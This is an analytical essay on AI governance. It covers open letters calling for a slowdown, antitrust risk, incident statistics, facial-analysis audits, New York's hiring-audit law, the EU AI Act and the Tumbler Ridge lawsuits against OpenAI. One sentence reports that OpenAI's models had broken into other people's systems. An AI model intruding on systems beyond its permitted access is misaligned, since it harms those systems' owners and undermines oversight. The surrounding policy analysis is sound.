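A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone might slow down if its rivals had to as well. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), written for the Global Network Initiative, an organisation concerned with human rights in technology, compares the letter with three others.

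| Letter | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier developers | Competition that drives companies and countries to neglect safety |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | More than 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | The terms on which outsiders assess AI from inside a company |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Independent evaluations that people can compare across countries |
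| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | 84 people and groups, mostly outside Europe and North America | Human rights and existing inequalities |

All four letters respond to the pace of AI development and support independent oversight. But the letters have different priorities, and few people signed more than one, which Pielemeier sees as a sign of poor coordination. Pielemeier is not neutral, since the Global Network Initiative helps lead the project behind the human rights letter.

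Signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than slowing down. The employees' letter is still informative because its signatories know the companies from the inside and asked for limits on their own employers' work. By signing, they also showed that they did not expect their employers' voluntary commitments to be enough.

Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

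American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, because customers then get less for their money. The subscribers would normally have to prove an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough by themselves. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules. The suit may well fail, but it could still discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers may advise against any conversation with a rival about when to release a model. Each company remains free to hold back alone, but it would then lose more ground to its rivals than if they all held back together, which the law makes risky.

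Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use an exemption to divide up a market. The White House accord, which the companies signed 11 days after the suit, gave their meetings political support, but a president's approval does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful.

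Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every American company. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

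Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much restraint is necessary. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks that small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Their disagreement depends mainly on how long researchers will need to learn to align systems more capable than people, and neither a company policy nor an American law can settle that question.

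### Why some commitments lasted and others did not

The two commitments that companies deleted had no end date. Google had promised to stay out of some markets for good, and Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay were limited, and each company decided when to resume. Companies seem more willing to accept a sacrifice they can predict, but the risks that worry people most may require restraint for much longer than six weeks.

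Visible failure also helps companies adopt and keep principles. Google adopted its principles during a public protest, and OpenAI tightened its controls after its models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while the danger that promise addressed was still a forecast. A scandal isn't always necessary, though, since Anthropic's delay in November followed no incident.

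The three companies differed in costs, publicity and leadership, and three cases are too few to tell which factor mattered most. Each company could change the text of its principles without anyone else's consent, and Google removed its exclusions within five days of their last recorded appearance. A company that wanted the public to rely on a promise could commit itself by contract to give a year's notice before weakening it. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to respond, and the company would find it harder to drop the promise when keeping it became expensive.

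## Measured harm under principles, audits and law

Whether a company keeps its promises, even expensive ones, does not show whether it has prevented or caused harm. To find out whether principles, audits or laws make people safer, researchers have to measure harm, or at least how AI systems in real use treat people. They have rarely managed to do this, and the most easily available figure, the number of reported incidents, can rise even as AI becomes safer.

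### What incident counts leave out

Suppose use of a type of AI system triples from one year to the next, while reported incidents rise from 100 to 150.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |

The count has risen by 50%, while the rate has fallen by 50%. The rate matters to someone deciding whether to use the system, and the count matters to a government deciding how much help victims will need.

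Reports also miss many incidents, so the same number of reports could reflect a large fall in the incident rate or no change. If journalists covered 20 per cent of incidents in the first year and 40 per cent in the second, the true numbers were 500 and 375, and the rate fell by three-quarters, from 50 to 12.5 per million uses. If coverage instead fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the true numbers were 250 and 750, and the rate stayed at 25 per million.

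Even a real fall in the rate would not show what caused it, since developers also improve their products for commercial reasons. A comparison group would help, but good ones are hard to find because developers often sell the same model in many countries and many published principles within a few years of one another.

The AI Incident Database (2026) had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026, after adding 148 numbers in three months. It added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Editors assign a number when they add an incident, which may be long after it happened, so part of the increase may reflect how fast they work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. These annual figures aren't final either, because the database keeps adding incidents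 from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

These totals come without a count of how often people used AI. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so it will tend to miss harms that no journalist hears about, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software that the applicant never learns of.

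The OECD runs a larger monitor, which listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm. The monitor draws on news reports, and one of its newest entries was a lawsuit by a Dutch data company over the use of its product database to train ChatGPT. That dispute may be serious, but it is very different from an injury. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure is closer to a rate than a raw count is, but a surge in stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

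A third project sorts incidents by severity and type of risk, which helps separate deaths from embarrassing chatbot replies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the project uses language models for this because people can't keep up with the number of reports. Sorting makes the reports more useful but doesn't add the incidents that nobody reported.

### The facial analysis companies that an audit named

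Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the same test on a product twice. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, that classify people in photographs as male or female. They used photographs of parliamentarians, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. They sent the results to the companies in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

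All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
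| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Darker-skinned women had faced the highest error rate, and at the three named companies that rate fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so greater fairness did not reduce accuracy.

This is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure changed products already on sale, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast. Their overall error rates in 2018 were 8.7 and 6.6 per cent, within the range of 6.2 to 12.1 per cent that the named companies had before the audit. This similarity suggests that the publicity made a difference. Naming several rivals at once may have helped, since each company could see that its competitors had a reason to fix the problem.

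Measured error rates also depend on who does the measuring. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17 per cent in the repeat audit. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

Raji and Buolamwini measured errors rather than the harm they caused, and progress on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, examined 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match could lead the police to the wrong person. Fixing such errors could also cause other harms, because a more accurate program is more useful for surveillance. IBM tried to make its training data more diverse by collecting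 photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their faces.

A concern for fairness prompted the audit, but IBM's published principles for trust and transparency can't explain why its program improved. The company released the better version in February 2018, three months before it published the principles.

### New York City's hiring law

Volunteers can continue an audit only while they have the interest and funding. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require regular bias audits of commercial software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 and sets out its main duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use software to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless the software has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must also publish information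 about the audit and notify the people being assessed.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. The hiring program in the earlier example selected 56 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B, so its impact ratio for group B would be

38% / 56% ≈ 0.68

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.68 and keep using the program without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

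*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for the published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked through the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

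These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same program and reach different conclusions because one gives the program's scores more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have sent notices by email, or may not have used such software.

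The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers used software that the law covers. If 140 did, 10 per cent of them had posted an audit, but if only 20 did, 70 per cent had.

The published audit results may reflect which employers chose to publish more than how fair hiring software is. Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing one, while a discrimination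 suit based on a published audit could cost far more.

Even a published audit may be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a program, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits were published in the law's first six months.

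The law did change at least one employer's conduct. The company told the researchers that it complied by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters judge people without the software, which nobody measured. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination in employment, increasing it or making it harder to monitor reliably.

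### The official review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". Of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's public helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

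The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so checking them could not reveal employers that had published nothing.

*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) gives part of the explanation. The commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and had not received many complaints. The lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often can't tell that software has assessed them, and those who called might not have got through.

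Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* had stated that the law gave the department no power to do this, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

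Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. WilmerHale, a law firm, defends companies in such cases, so it has some interest in making enforcement sound alarming, but the department does have more resources than it had in 2023.

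### From the EU's guidelines to its AI Act

The European Union took longer to move from principles to law, but its law covers much more than hiring. In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group turned them into a checklist in 2020, and that year the Commission proposed legal duties for high-risk uses. The Commission published a draft law in 2021, and the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

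The Act's preamble names the guidelines and lists all seven requirements. Most also have a recognisable counterpart among the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in 2019 | Main counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee a system and stop it |
| Robustness and safety | Systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers must control the quality of training data |
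| Transparency | Developers must give the organisations using a system clear instructions |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Developers must examine their data for possible bias |
| Social and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Developers must manage risks and keep records |

The Act matches the guidelines only loosely. Its requirement to examine data for bias is much narrower than the guidelines' principle of fairness, and environmental well-being remained largely optional. But legislators went further than the guidelines by banning some practices. Although industry representatives had got the red lines deleted from the guidelines in 2019, the Act prohibits social scoring and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that infers emotions at work or in schools.

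Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes how the Act is meant to work for a high-risk system, such as hiring software:

1. The developer identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, and takes measures to reduce them.
2. A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
3. The developer registers the system in an EU database and signs a declaration of conformity before selling it.
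4. Authorities monitor the market, and the organisations using the system report serious incidents.
5. If the system changes substantially, it has to go through the assessment again.

In principle, the EU's approach avoids two weaknesses of the New York law. Most employers rent their hiring software and can't inspect how it works, so the EU places the main duties on the developer. The EU's database should also show which systems are on the market, although a developer can still argue that its system isn't high-risk.

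Fry objects that the Act sorts uses of AI into risk levels without explaining how the risks were calculated. For new and powerful models, nobody knows how likely a harm is, or perhaps even what kind of harm to expect. Fry adds that which harms count as serious reflects the interests of influential people. This warning is reasonable for frontier models but less persuasive for hiring, where legislators can justify strict rules by how much a job matters to people, without quantifying the probability of discrimination.

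The Act applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of those models in August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. On either timetable, researchers have had too little time to find out whether the Act has improved how hiring software in Europe treats people.

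### A self-assessment that can stop a project

Governments can also attach consequences to principles within their own administration. Fry reports that by 2022 New South Wales had become the first Australian jurisdiction to adopt a framework for assessing government AI projects. Projects above a certain level of funding must use it. The people completing the assessment identify the project's risks and ways to reduce them, then rate the remaining risk under each of five ethics principles. The result determines whether the project continues unchanged, changes, goes to further review or stops.

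For example, an agency might plan to use software to decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. When assessing fairness, staff might find that the software picks out people from one suburb far more often than people from others. They could remove postcodes from the data and test it again. If the difference remained, the rating would stay high, and the agency would have to change the project or stop it.

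This goes further than most frameworks because it turns a vague principle into a decision on a particular project. It also requires that decision at a set time, whereas ethics specialists in companies often have to wait for someone to consult them. But it is a self-assessment, and people who have spent months on a project may not want to rate it as too dangerous. A funding threshold is also an imperfect guide to risk, since a cheap program can still wrongly cut off someone's income.

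Canada's federal departments use a similar self-assessment, with questions about how an automated system affects rights, health, the economy and the environment. In both places, the most useful evidence would be a public list of the projects that officials changed or stopped, with their reasons. If agencies assessed hundreds of projects and stopped none, either they proposed only good ones or the assessment was a formality. An outside team could find out which by reassessing a random sample of the projects.

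### Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Regulators usually try to prevent harm, while courts can make a company pay for it afterwards. In a typical negligence case, the people suing must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused their loss by doing so. The prospect of having to pay damages may make other companies more careful, even if no law specifies exactly what they must do.

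On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. By late November OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over the shooting in a US federal court, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier, and that its staff banned the account without telling the police. It says the activity did not meet its threshold at the time for contacting the police. It has since changed its criteria and says it would now report the same activity.

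The plaintiffs' allegations are more serious, but no court has yet tested them at trial. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the number of claims had reached 37 by then. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the provincial government then sued. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

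OpenAI asked the courts on 7 December to dismiss the cases. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, is that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Californian courts have recognised since the 1970s that psychotherapists may have to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI argues that it is not in the same position. It also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may help answer criticism of the chatbot, but they have less bearing on what OpenAI's staff should have done once they had seen the account.

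If the courts accept that there was no duty, the negligence claims could fail before anyone decides whether a warning would have saved lives. The case shows a limit of liability as well as its power, because publishing a principle about preventing harm does not automatically give a company a legal duty to the people it might have protected.

A duty to report would also put innocent users under suspicion. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detection system that found 90 of them but wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would flag about 10,090 people, of whom fewer than 1 per cent would be planning an attack. These numbers are invented, and human reviewers could rule out many of the false alarms. Machado points out that someone who writes about violence may be working on a novel or describing a fear, and recommends a clear legal threshold,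 human review and a way for people to challenge mistakes.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Machado observes, this figure does not show how many credible threats the company missed, how many people it wrongly reported or what the police did next. It also doesn't distinguish the effect of the lawsuits from the effects of the shooting and the Canadian government's pressure on OpenAI to change its criteria. The new criteria are still voluntary, and OpenAI could change them again.

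### Whether law makes principles unnecessary

One interpretation of these cases is that law changes what companies do and principles add little. For five years, companies could ignore the EU's guidelines without legal penalty. The New York employer that stopped using automated tools in the city did so to comply with a law. Practitioners elsewhere have also described law as their main reason for acting on ethical principles.

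Legislators also took many of their ideas from older regulation rather than from AI ethics. American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, decades before anyone published principles for AI, and the New York audits measure much the same thing. The EU's conformity assessments come from its laws on product safety. Fry traces risk-based regulation, which matches rules to levels of risk, to Britain in the 1990s and also finds it in food safety and banking.

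The opposite interpretation is that principles supplied the law's content. The Act's preamble supports this, as does the resemblance between the guidelines and the duties for high-risk systems. The connection is more direct in New South Wales, where officials rate each project on an assessment form that uses the principles as headings.

But a resemblance does not show that the law would have been different without the guidelines. EU data protection law already gave people some right to human intervention in automated decisions, for example, and might have led legislators to require human oversight anyway. Most likely, the guidelines helped legislators choose and organise the duties, while older laws supplied the procedures and penalties. This contribution was useful, but it doesn't show that voluntary principles changed how companies behaved in the meantime.

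New York's law shows that a binding rule may not work in practice, although both interpretations also rest on the assumption that it will. Employers decided whether the law covered them, the law set no minimum impact ratio, and the agency enforcing it lacked expertise and relied on complaints, which it rarely received. Critics say voluntary principles have much the same weaknesses. Legislators could fix some of them by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, setting a minimum ratio and publishing all the audits in one place.

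New York's department recently gained staff and money while the hiring law remained in place, which gives researchers a chance to measure what enforcement adds. They could send matched applications from fictitious candidates of different races to employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law, and repeat this each year. If the racial gap in interview invitations narrowed more in New York as inspections increased, that would be much better evidence of reduced harm than the number of audits on employers' websites.
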